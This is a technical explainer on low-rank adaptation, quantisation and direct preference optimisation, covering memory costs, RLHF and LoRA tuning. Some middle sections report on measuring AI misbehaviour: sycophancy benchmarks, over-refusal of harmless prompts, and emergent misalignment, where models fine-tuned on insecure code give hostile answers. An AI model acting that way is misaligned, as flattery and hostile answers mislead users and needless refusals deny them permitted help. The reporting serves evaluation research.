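# Low-rank adaptation, quantisation and direct preference optimisation: cheap ways to adapt and align language models

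## What it costs to fine-tune, align and run a language model

Low-rank adaptation, quantisation and direct preference optimisation are three methods for adapting or running a large language model on less hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small correction to a model and leaves the model's own weights (the numbers that make it up) unchanged. Quantisation stores those weights in fewer bits. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one better and one worse, replacing a more cumbersome procedure built on reinforcement learning. Practitioners often treat each method as a substitute for something more expensive: LoRA for training every weight, a quantised model for the original, and DPO for reinforcement learning. To judge whether the cheaper option gives the same result, one has to check both what the model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether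 it still declines dangerous requests. This also requires knowing what the more expensive procedures involve and where their cost comes from.

### How a model becomes an assistant

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It has a stack of layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers that represents the text so far by several large grids of numbers called weight matrices. A model with 8 billion parameters, the running example from here on, has 8 billion entries in these matrices.

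Training adjusts the model's weights. A program runs some text through the model and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted that text. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss, and the cycle repeats over a vast body of text.

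Pretraining produces a base model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, this model has learned only to predict the next token, so it tends to continue questions rather than answer them. Developers then make it useful through post-training, whose usual order is now fairly settled. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses to instructions. Preference training follows, using pairs of responses with the better one marked. Last, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check. In the recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows, those tasks are mathematics problems with known answers and instructions where a rule can test whether the model complied.

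DPO is one way to do the second stage. LoRA can be used in any stage, because it determines which weights are updated, not what the model learns from. Quantisation usually comes last, when the model is ready for use.

### The memory sum

Full fine-tuning trains a model further and allows every weight to change. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the standard explanation of why this needs far more memory than the model itself. Each weight usually takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the example model occupies 16 GB. The gradient adds another 2 bytes per weight. Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps two 32-bit running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because a single update is often so small that 16-bit rounding would erase it.

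| What the training run holds | Bytes per parameter | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16 bits | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16 bits | 2 | 16 GB |
| High-precision copy of the weights, 32 bits | 4 | 32 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32 bits each | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total before activations | 16 | 128 GB |

Some software keeps the gradients in 32 bits as well. *ChunkFT* (2026) counts 18 bytes per parameter on that basis, which would bring the example to 144 GB. Either total exceeds the 80 GB of memory on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU).

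Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass uses. This memory grows with the length of the texts and the number of texts in a batch. *ZeRO* gives the example of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on batches of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each. Its activations take up roughly 60 GB, compared with 24 GB for everything in the table. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them when needed cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB, but requires a third more computation.

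This estimate matches what researchers do in practice. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fully fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters, which needs 512 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and spread the work over eight H100s. Their LoRA runs on the same model fitted on a single, smaller machine. Another option is to move the data instead of shrinking it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SlideDP*, fully fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards by keeping the high-precision copy and the running averages in the computer's main memory. Those two items alone still take up about 860 GB at that size, but main memory is cheaper than memory on graphics cards.

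### Why generating text is slow

Running a finished model requires no gradients or optimiser, so the 16 GB of weights accounts for most of the memory it needs. The difficulty is speed, because the model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch every weight from memory to do just one multiplication and one addition with it (*LazyWeights*, 2026). The time per token is therefore roughly the size of the weights divided by the rate at which memory can deliver them.

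*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives round figures for an ordinary desktop or server processor, which can read about 50 GB per second from memory and do about a trillion arithmetic operations per second. For each token, the example model needs 0.32 seconds to read 16 GB and 0.016 seconds for the arithmetic. The processor therefore spends about 95% of its time waiting for memory and produces about three tokens a second. Halving the bytes per weight would nearly double the speed.

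The rule has limits. Serving many users together (batching) helps because the processor reads the weights once for all of them. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) finds that the arithmetic done per byte rises roughly in proportion to the number of requests. But each conversation has its own cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens, which the processor must reread at every step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that for long texts this cache can outgrow the weights, and batching does not reduce the reading it requires. Smaller weights also save little time when the processor is so weak that arithmetic is the slow part, as *LazyWeights* reports for a small Nano board.

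### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Slow generation matters for training too, because the classical form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), generates text throughout. RLHF starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, describes RLHF as the procedure that DPO is meant to replace.

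The model first generates two responses to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. These preference pairs train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The larger the gap between two scores, the higher the probability the reward model assigns to a person preferring the higher-scoring response.

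The language model, called the policy in this setting, is then trained in a loop. It writes fresh responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy. PPO makes tokens more probable where they led to a better result than expected and less probable where they led to a worse one. A further model, the critic, predicts the expected result. PPO also clips its updates, so that once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* that PPO limits updates because large ones tend to destabilise training and leave the policy worse than before.

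To limit drift over the whole run, the training program also subtracts from each score a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, so a policy that produces very different responses can get high scores for bad text. Without the penalty, the policy may also end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

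RLHF in this form uses four models: the policy and critic, which are trained, and the reward and reference models, which are frozen. If each has 8 billion parameters, the trained models need 128 GB each and the frozen ones 16 GB each, for a total of 288 GB before activations. Some versions need less memory. *RPEG* (2026) describes versions in which the policy and critic share most of their weights, and mentions GRPO, a variant of PPO that drops the critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt.

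The share of training time spent generating responses varies a good deal with the set-up. Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-RL*, timed reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that generation took over 70% of the time once responses could run past 8,000 tokens. *RLHFSpec* (2025) puts the share in RLHF above 68%. But in a typical PPO step in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), generation took 181 of 582 seconds, while training the two models took 311 (160 for the policy and 151 for the critic).

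### Which method cuts which cost

There are three separate costs here, and each method goes after one of them.

Of the 16 bytes per parameter, 14 are needed only for weights being trained, because they hold the gradient, the running averages and a high-precision copy. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a correction made of two thin matrices, which removes nearly all of those 14 bytes, but the frozen weights still take up 16 GB.

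That remainder depends on the number of bits per weight, which quantisation reduces by rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. Quantisation also speeds up generation when reading the weights is the bottleneck.

DPO removes the sampling loop, along with its reward model and critic, and trains the policy directly on a fixed collection of preference pairs. A model still has to write the responses in those pairs, but only once, before training, and developers often reuse a public collection. DPO alone does not reduce the memory needed to train the policy itself, which is still 128 GB if every weight may change, so people combine it with low-rank adaptation and quantisation.

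### The behaviours at stake

Models' capabilities are relatively easy to compare because mathematics problems and exam questions have right answers. The behaviours that matter for alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, must be defined more carefully.

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, drew such requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and had another language model label each response as refusal or compliance. A cruder method searches the response for stock phrases of refusal. Kadadekar flagged any model for which the two methods' refusal rates differed by 20 percentage points or more. Kadadekar also measured *truthfulness* with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and again used a model to label the answers.

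A model that refused every request would score perfectly on refusing harmful ones, so *over-refusal*, refusing harmless requests, needs to be measured separately. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) criticises evaluations that combine the two into one rate. Test prompts for over-refusal sound sensitive but are safe. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 such prompts from one benchmark and 214 from another, and counts evasive answers as well as outright refusals.

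*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measure it with three existing benchmarks:

- SycEval lets a model answer a mathematical or medical question correctly, then pushes back with increasingly weighty objections, up to a citation, and counts how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
- A set by Perez and colleagues has users describe their background and beliefs before asking for an opinion, and counts how often the model sides with them.
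- ELEPHANT looks at personal advice, including replies to people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and counts how often the model validates them, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scores about 46%, 94% and 74% on these benchmarks. Because the benchmarks measure different things, a claim that some method "raises sycophancy" means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

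*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. In the usual test, as Drake and Eberstadt describe it, the fine-tuned model answers eight open-ended questions many times, and a judge scores each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Papers calculate the misalignment rate from different totals. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original experiment on an open model, the rate was 6.6% of coherent answers but 4.8% of all answers.

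### Model judges and their errors

Most of these measurements rely on a language model as judge, because people are too slow and too expensive to read tens of thousands of responses. The judges do reasonably well on ordinary outputs. Drake and Eberstadt's judge agreed with GPT-4o, the judge in the original work, on 97.8% of 678 answers. It agreed with the two researchers' own blind labels on 176 of 200 answers, or 88%, in a sample they had deliberately weighted towards answers the judge had flagged. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that people would agree as well, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that researchers studying sycophancy typically never compare their judges with people.

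Judges are less reliable on unusual text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several safety judges with thousands of human labels on responses to adversarial prompts, which are designed to break a model's safeguards, and finds accuracy close to chance. Because people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful, the result is better evidence about false alarms than about missed harm. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed a verdict when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with their prior leaning.

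Comparing two versions of one model with the same prompts and the same judge removes only some of this error, because fine-tuning or quantisation may change a model's style and the judge may react to the style. Large effects still seem reliable enough. When Kadadekar had a second judge relabel 11,470 responses, the two judges agreed on 89.9%, and none of the study's most worrying cases changed category. Emergent misalignment is harder to measure because its rates are often only a few per cent, so a matched control is more useful than a high agreement score. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original experiment, their judge flagged 16 of 400 answers from the model trained on insecure code and none of 400 from a model trained on secure code.

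## How low-rank adaptation works

Most of the 128 GB needed to fully fine-tune the example model is overhead for trainable weights, and LoRA avoids nearly all of it by training only a small correction. Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021). They built on earlier evidence that a model can learn a new task even when training can move its weights in only a small, randomly chosen set of directions. From this they guessed that the change fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix has low rank.

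### Rank

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which one can produce all its rows by scaling and adding. The matrix with rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18) has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of (4, 5, 6). Each of its nine entries is a number from the column (1, 2, 3) times a number from the row (4, 5, 6), so those six numbers determine the whole matrix. Adding another rank-1 matrix, with a different column and row, generally gives a matrix of rank 2.

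At this size the saving is trivial, since the change takes six numbers instead of nine. But a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, has 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 change to it takes 16 columns and 16 rows of 4,096 numbers each. Together these hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as the full matrix.

### The formula and one training step

LoRA replaces each chosen weight matrix W with

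W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank and α is a constant that the developer sets. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. W stays frozen, and training changes only A and B. At the start, A holds small random numbers and B holds zeros, so their product is zero and the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original.

A layer with two inputs, two outputs and a rank-1 adapter shows how training starts from there. Let α/r be 1, A the row (0.1, 0.2), B the column (0, 0) and the input (3, 1). In the forward pass, the processor multiplies the input by W as usual. It also multiplies the input by A to get 0.5, then multiplies that by B to get (0, 0). Adding this to the result from W leaves the layer's original output unchanged.

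Suppose the loss has gradient (1, −2) with respect to the two outputs, so the first output should fall and the second should rise. In the backward pass, B's gradient is (1, −2) times A's output of 0.5, or (0.5, −1). A's gradient is zero, because A affects the output only through B, which is still zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of each step, plain gradient descent moves B to (−0.05, 0.1) and leaves A unchanged. Given the same input again, the adapter adds (−0.025, 0.05) to the output, a small move in the right direction. B is no longer zero, so A now gets a gradient too.

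If A and B both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and training would never begin. Starting with B random and A zero, the reverse of the usual arrangement, also works, but the choice affects how the adapter learns. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) analysed a simplified version of training and found that with the usual start (A random, B zero), changes to A contribute less and less as the rank grows. A then acts almost as a fixed random filter on the input, and the learning happens mainly in B. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes a consistent result from Zhu and colleagues, who found that freezing A and training only B halved the number of trained weights and gave better results on new data.

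### What LoRA saves in memory

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by an AI company, counts 0.70 billion adapter weights at rank 256 on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The count is proportional to the rank, so rank 16 gives about 44 million, or 0.55% of the model. With the same bytes per weight as before, the sum for the example model becomes:

| What the training run holds | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 |
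|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16 bits | 16 GB | 16.1 GB |
| Gradients, 16 bits | 16 GB | 0.09 GB |
| High-precision copy of trained weights | 32 GB | 0.18 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 64 GB | 0.35 GB |
| Total before activations | 128 GB | 16.7 GB |

Apart from activations, the frozen weights now take up nearly all the memory. This is why lowering the rank further saves little, and why people also store the frozen model in 4 bits. LoRA does not shrink the activations, because the gradient of A depends on the layer's input, which the program still has to keep for the backward pass.

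Measured savings are often smaller than the table suggests, because the baseline varies. Mao and colleagues cite measurements by Pan and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one text at a time. Full fine-tuning took about 60 GB and LoRA about 23 GB. LoRA removed about 25 GB of optimiser memory and 14 GB of gradients, but added about 2 GB of weights and activations. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning would have needed 112 GB, so Pan and colleagues probably kept the optimiser's numbers in 16 bits as well.

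### Why a training step still costs two thirds as much

LoRA trains less than 1% of the weights, but a training step still needs about two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab shows this by counting the multiplications for a single N-by-N matrix.

In full fine-tuning, the forward pass multiplies a layer's input by its N × N weight matrix, which takes N² multiply-and-add operations. The backward pass takes another N² to compute how the loss depends on the layer's input, which is needed to compute gradients for the layers below. It then takes N² more to compute how the loss depends on each weight in the matrix, for a total of 3N².

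LoRA avoids computing only the gradient for the frozen weights. It still needs the forward product to produce an output, and the gradient for the layer's input because the adapters in the layers below depend on it. The forward and backward computations for A and B add 6Nr operations, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 33.9 million operations instead of 50.3 million, or 67% as many.

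The one-third cut in arithmetic is calculated, not measured, and it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. A cut of that size should raise throughput by half, but measured gains fall on both sides of this figure. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 with LoRA, throughput rose by a third, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU. Mao and colleagues report that LoRA ran 1.9 times as fast as full fine-tuning in the Llama 2 comparison, which is more than the saved arithmetic can explain. They attribute the gain to lower memory use.

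### The original claims for GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and in 2021 few organisations could fine-tune a model that large. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory for training by a factor of three, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. With rank 4 on two of the matrices in each layer, the saved file shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised versions sharing one copy of the original model would need about 354 GB instead of 35 TB. Hu and colleagues also reported quality on a par with full fine-tuning or better, but later work on harder tasks has qualified that claim.

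The 10,000-fold reduction applies to the number of trained weights and the size of the file that holds them. Training still needed 350 GB of memory, which is the size of the 175 billion frozen weights at 2 bytes each.

### Merging an adapter, or serving many

After training, a developer can multiply B by A, scale the result and add it to W. The merged model has the same size and shape as the original and runs at the same speed. Subtracting the scaled product recovers the original weights, so a server can swap one adapter for another.

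Merging suits a single adapter with heavy traffic. It works badly when many users each want a different adapter, as Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) explain in *S-LoRA*. The server must either hold a full copy of the model for every adapter or swap adapters in and out and handle their requests one after another. In both cases, it cannot batch requests for different adapters together.

A server can instead keep the adapters separate. It puts requests for different adapters in one batch and multiplies them all by the shared W, then computes each request's own small correction and adds it to the result. The server stores the adapters in main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. For the example model, a rank-16 adapter takes up 88 MB in 16 bits. A hundred adapters plus the base model take up about 25 GB, compared with 1.6 TB for a hundred full copies. One early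 public demonstration, *LoRA Land* (2024), served 25 fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models from a single GPU.

Keeping adapters separate slows generation more than the tiny amount of extra arithmetic would suggest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRazor*, timed a 3-billion-parameter model on batches of 256 requests. The time to produce one token for each request rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds as the number of different adapters in the batch went from 8 to 128. Part of the slowdown occurs because vLLM, the widely used serving software they tested, schedules enough GPU work for the whole batch for every adapter, even one that serves ten requests. Trimming this excess cut the time spent on the adapters by 28% at 128 adapters. Separate adapters also use more memory, because the cache of intermediate results from one adapter is generally invalid for another. Two adapters that process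 the same long document each need their own cache.

Some serving systems gain speed by changing what the adapter does. The full LoRazor system stops applying an adapter partway through a response and lets the base model finish. This raises the number of requests served per second by up to three times, but lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and classed 25 as approximate, meaning their outputs can differ from those of the same adapters served in the standard way. Evaluation results for a fine-tuned model may therefore not hold when an approximate system serves it.

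Reports of servers with thousands of adapters also warrant some caution. Among the 47 systems for which Kliukovkin found a figure, the main experiment used a median of 20 adapters, and only four used 1,000 or more. The very large numbers usually come from separate runs, often using adapters with random weights or many copies of a few trained ones.

### Which layers get an adapter

Each layer of a typical model has four attention matrices, which carry information between tokens, and two or three feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, partly for simplicity, and many people copied this choice.

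Adapting only the attention matrices now looks like a mistake. Thinking Machines Lab compared two sets of adapters of nearly equal size on Llama-3.1-8B, one on the attention matrices (0.25 billion weights at rank 256) and one on the feed-forward matrices (0.24 billion at rank 128). The feed-forward adapters learned clearly better, and adding attention adapters to them gave no further improvement, possibly because the feed-forward matrices hold most of the model's weights and so have the most influence on how a training step changes the output.

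Adapting every matrix is now common. Kliukovkin examined 7,051 public adapters for seven popular models and found that 75% covered all seven matrices in each layer, while under 10% covered only the two that Hu and colleagues had mostly used. The median rank was 16. The median file for an 8-billion-parameter model was 160 MiB. Weights were usually stored as 32-bit numbers, so a file of that size holds about 42 million of them, close to the 44 million calculated above.

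### The scaling factor

The factor α/r is there so that a developer can change the rank without retuning everything else. BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, each the product of a column of B and the matching row of A. At the first training step, each of these matrices changes by the same amount on average, whatever the rank. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the model starts learning at the same pace at rank 4 as at rank 400. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab suspected a bug because the early learning curves for different ranks were so similar.

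In *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, Kalajdzievski (2023) argues that dividing by r scales the adapter down too much at high ranks. In a mathematical analysis of very large ranks, the adapter's outputs and gradients keep a steady size only if the divisor is the square root of r. With α at 16, raising the rank from 16 to 256 cuts the ordinary factor from 1 to 0.06, but the rank-stabilised factor only from 4 to 1. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 at ranks from 4 to 2,048. All ranks ended at about the same loss with α/r, so the extra weights didn't help, but higher ranks did better with α/√r.

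That experiment used the same learning rate for every rank, and that rate was low for LoRA. Thinking Machines Lab kept α/r, tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and found that higher ranks did help in long training runs. So at least part of the stall probably came from steps that were too small. A badly chosen scaling factor can still leave much of a large adapter's capacity unused. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) trained a small language model with a rank of 768 and α fixed at 8. The weight change had an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that matter) below 50. The effective rank was much higher when α increased in proportion to the rank.

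### The learning rate

LoRA usually needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tested a range of rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated the factor at 9.8, though about 15 seemed better for very short runs. Its *LoRA Primer*, a guide to the company's training service, warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. Any comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning that uses the same rate for both is therefore suspect.

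Thinking Machines Lab says it cannot adequately explain why the ratio is ten. A simple derivation predicts a ratio equal to the model's width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and the lab's α of 32.

Two later studies suggest that the tenfold factor comes from the usual settings rather than from low rank itself. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) confirms the ratio when α is 16, but as α increased, the best learning rate fell and the model fitted the data better. At the learning rate of full fine-tuning, the best α was at least 256 in all four set-ups and grew roughly with the square root of the rank. Chen and colleagues instead started with B random and A zero, and dropped the division by r. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate then matched that of full fine-tuning at every rank.

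Raising α and raising the learning rate both make the correction grow faster, but they have different effects because A and B change together. In a single step, the product BA changes by B times the change in A, plus the change in B times A, plus the product of the two changes. The first two terms are useful, but the third does not reliably lower the loss. Doubling the learning rate doubles the first two terms and quadruples the third, whereas doubling α doubles all three. It is less clear whether this matters much in practice, as Thinking Machines Lab could not improve on an α of 32. It is safest to assume that the factor of ten applies only with the standard initialisation and a small α, and that anyone who changes either should search for the learning rate again.

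### Relatives and variants

An older method than LoRA also trains only a small number of weights, by inserting *adapter layers*, which are small networks, between the model's existing layers. Because adapter layers contain a non-linear step, a developer cannot merge them into the model's weights, and the processor has to run them in sequence. Hu and colleagues measured 21–30% more time per pass on a small model handling one short text, but only 2–3% more with a batch of 32 longer texts. *Prompt tuning* leaves the weights unchanged and trains artificial tokens placed before the user's text. *Prefix tuning*, in its fuller form, also trains the tokens' intermediate results at every layer. Both use up part of the text length the model can handle.

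Researchers have also proposed dozens of changes to LoRA itself:

- DoRA trains the magnitude of the weights separately from their direction.
- PiSSA splits each weight matrix into rank-1 pieces ordered by size. It starts A and B from the largest pieces and freezes the rest.
- AdaLoRA lets the rank differ between matrices, by removing the least important pieces of each adapter during training.

The papers that introduced such variants often reported large gains over plain LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found that fewer than 30% of 64 earlier studies had tuned the learning rate. They tested nine variants, including DoRA and PiSSA but not AdaLoRA, and tuned the rate for each. Each variant's best result was within one or two percentage points of plain LoRA's, on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

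Their results for a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems show that comparing methods at a single learning rate can be misleading. At a rate of 0.00011, PiSSA scored 19.5% and plain LoRA 15.7%. At ten times that rate, LoRA led with 19.8% to PiSSA's 15.5%. When each method used its best rate, PiSSA reached 20.7% and LoRA 20.5%.

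## When a low-rank update matches full fine-tuning

LoRA variants differ little once the learning rate is tuned. Whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning is harder to answer, partly because "match" can mean three things. The two models may have the same loss, meaning that they predict text like the training data equally well. They may get the same score on the task, for example by solving as many programming problems. Or they may retain the original model's other skills equally well. Each needs its own test, because a model can match in loss and score and still have lost skills that the training data didn't cover.

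### The same loss

In the 2025 study that found the tenfold difference in learning rates, Thinking Machines Lab also compared the loss of low-rank updates with that of full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over two datasets: Tülu 3, a broad collection of instructions with answers, and part of OpenThoughts3, which contains worked solutions to reasoning problems. It tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning.

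High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but each further step lowered it by less. The lab concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on datasets of the size typical in post-training but falls behind in training that resembles pretraining. A LoRA step needs only about two thirds of the arithmetic of a full fine-tuning step, so when the two methods make equal progress per step, LoRA uses less computation overall. On a 1-billion-parameter model, however, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which the lab thinks may be random variation.

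Attention-only adapters did worse even with little data, and in reinforcement learning too. LoRA also had trouble with large batches, where each update uses many examples. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, its loss at large batch sizes stayed above that of full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. The lab's explanation is that a product of two matrices is probably harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the gap matters only if there is another reason to use large ones.

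mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* is an independent repetition on a smaller scale, with Qwen3-4B and 6,400 instruction examples. The loss on new examples was 1.8457 for both full fine-tuning and rank 256, 1.8473 for rank 16 and 1.8489 for rank 1. Attention-only adapters did worst, at 1.8548. The best learning rate for rank 256 was again ten times that of full fine-tuning. But the run lasted only 200 steps, and the order of the configurations kept changing along the way, so it supports parity on small datasets without testing where parity ends.

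### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH set, rewarding correct answers. Even a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise, and did so over a wider range of learning rates. The lab chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A larger experiment still used Qwen3-8B, on DeepMath, a collection of harder problems. Learning curves for the different ranks and for full fine-tuning were nearly identical, and models trained either way learned to check their work and backtrack.

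The lab had expected this result because of an argument about information:

1. Each response teaches the model at most about one bit. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, multiply a direction by a number. The direction depends only on the model and its response. The number reflects how much better than expected the reward was, so it alone carries information about what the task rewards. If it has two possible values, it carries at most one bit. The lab derives this limit mathematically and has not measured it.
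2. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, so it supplied at most 320,000 bits. This is a simple count.
3. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights, which is also a count.
4. Those weights have room for 320,000 bits. Earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks can store about two bits per weight, but they used synthetic data and very long training. The lab assumes that something similar holds for adapters. The assumption has plenty of slack, since 0.11 bits per weight would be enough.
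5. An adapter with enough room will learn as well as the full model. This is the weakest premise, and the lab itself notes that capacity guarantees nothing about how efficiently a model learns.

By the same reasoning, the lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose training used 5.3 million responses, but it did not test this.

Two smaller reproductions agree with the rank-1 result. mlsquare trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics for only 50 steps, or 12,800 responses, and found that rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, repeated the Thinking Machines Lab recipe on the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. Over 500 steps, the training reward followed the same curve for low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning, but Hugging Face did not compare accuracy on new problems.

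However, an adapter with enough capacity can still fall short of full fine-tuning. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on the hardest DeepMath problems, using the same training recipe at every rank. Accuracy was 79.3% at rank 1, 76.2% at rank 16 and 73.1% at rank 64, then fell to 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. Accuracy at rank 256 also collapsed with a second random seed, and larger batches did not prevent it. Since the smallest adapter did as well as any, the large ones must have failed in training rather than for lack of capacity. QuanTA, an adapter with a different structure, reached 84.0%, which was higher than the best LoRA run and competitive with full fine-tuning.

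Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse on the same base model with problems from the same collection, but it tuned the learning rate for each setting. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, length of training and learning-rate schedule. Their set-up was fragile in general, and every method collapsed under a constant learning rate, which the lab used throughout. High ranks also did no harm in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), which combines reinforcement learning with learning from a teacher model. The mean reward on GSM8K stayed between 0.824 and 0.844 as the rank rose from 8 to 128. A low rank still seems the safer choice for reinforcement learning, since it trains fewer parameters and these experiments show no clear benefit from a high one.

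### The same task score

The best-known evidence that LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning on task scores comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, with a learning-rate search for each method. For each subject they used a set of question-answer pairs, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and a far larger body of raw text, as in pretraining. They scored programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 problems with automatic tests, and mathematics with GSM8K.

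We can use the capacity argument to predict the results of these comparisons. A language model's loss on text is usually around one bit per token, so a dataset contains roughly one bit per token to memorise at most. In the example model, each unit of rank adds about 2.7 million adapter weights, which can store about 5.5 million bits at two bits per weight. The table shows each dataset's size divided by 5.5 million, along with the best scores that Biderman and colleagues found on their similar-sized model.

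| Training data | Tokens | Rank with enough room | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions and answers | 73 million | 14 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 103 million | 19 | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Raw mathematical text | 14.7 billion | about 2,700 | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Raw program code | 20 billion | about 3,700 | 26.3% | 22.4% |

The prediction holds for rank 256, which had ample capacity for the questions and answers but far too little for the raw text. On raw code, the adapter needed 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion. The prediction fails for low ranks, since rank 16 should have been enough for the programming questions but scored only 35.8% after four passes over the data, while rank 64 scored 41.7%. The two-bit figure describes how much a network can eventually absorb, and an adapter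 may learn too slowly long before it reaches that limit. Developers should therefore treat the calculated rank as a minimum.

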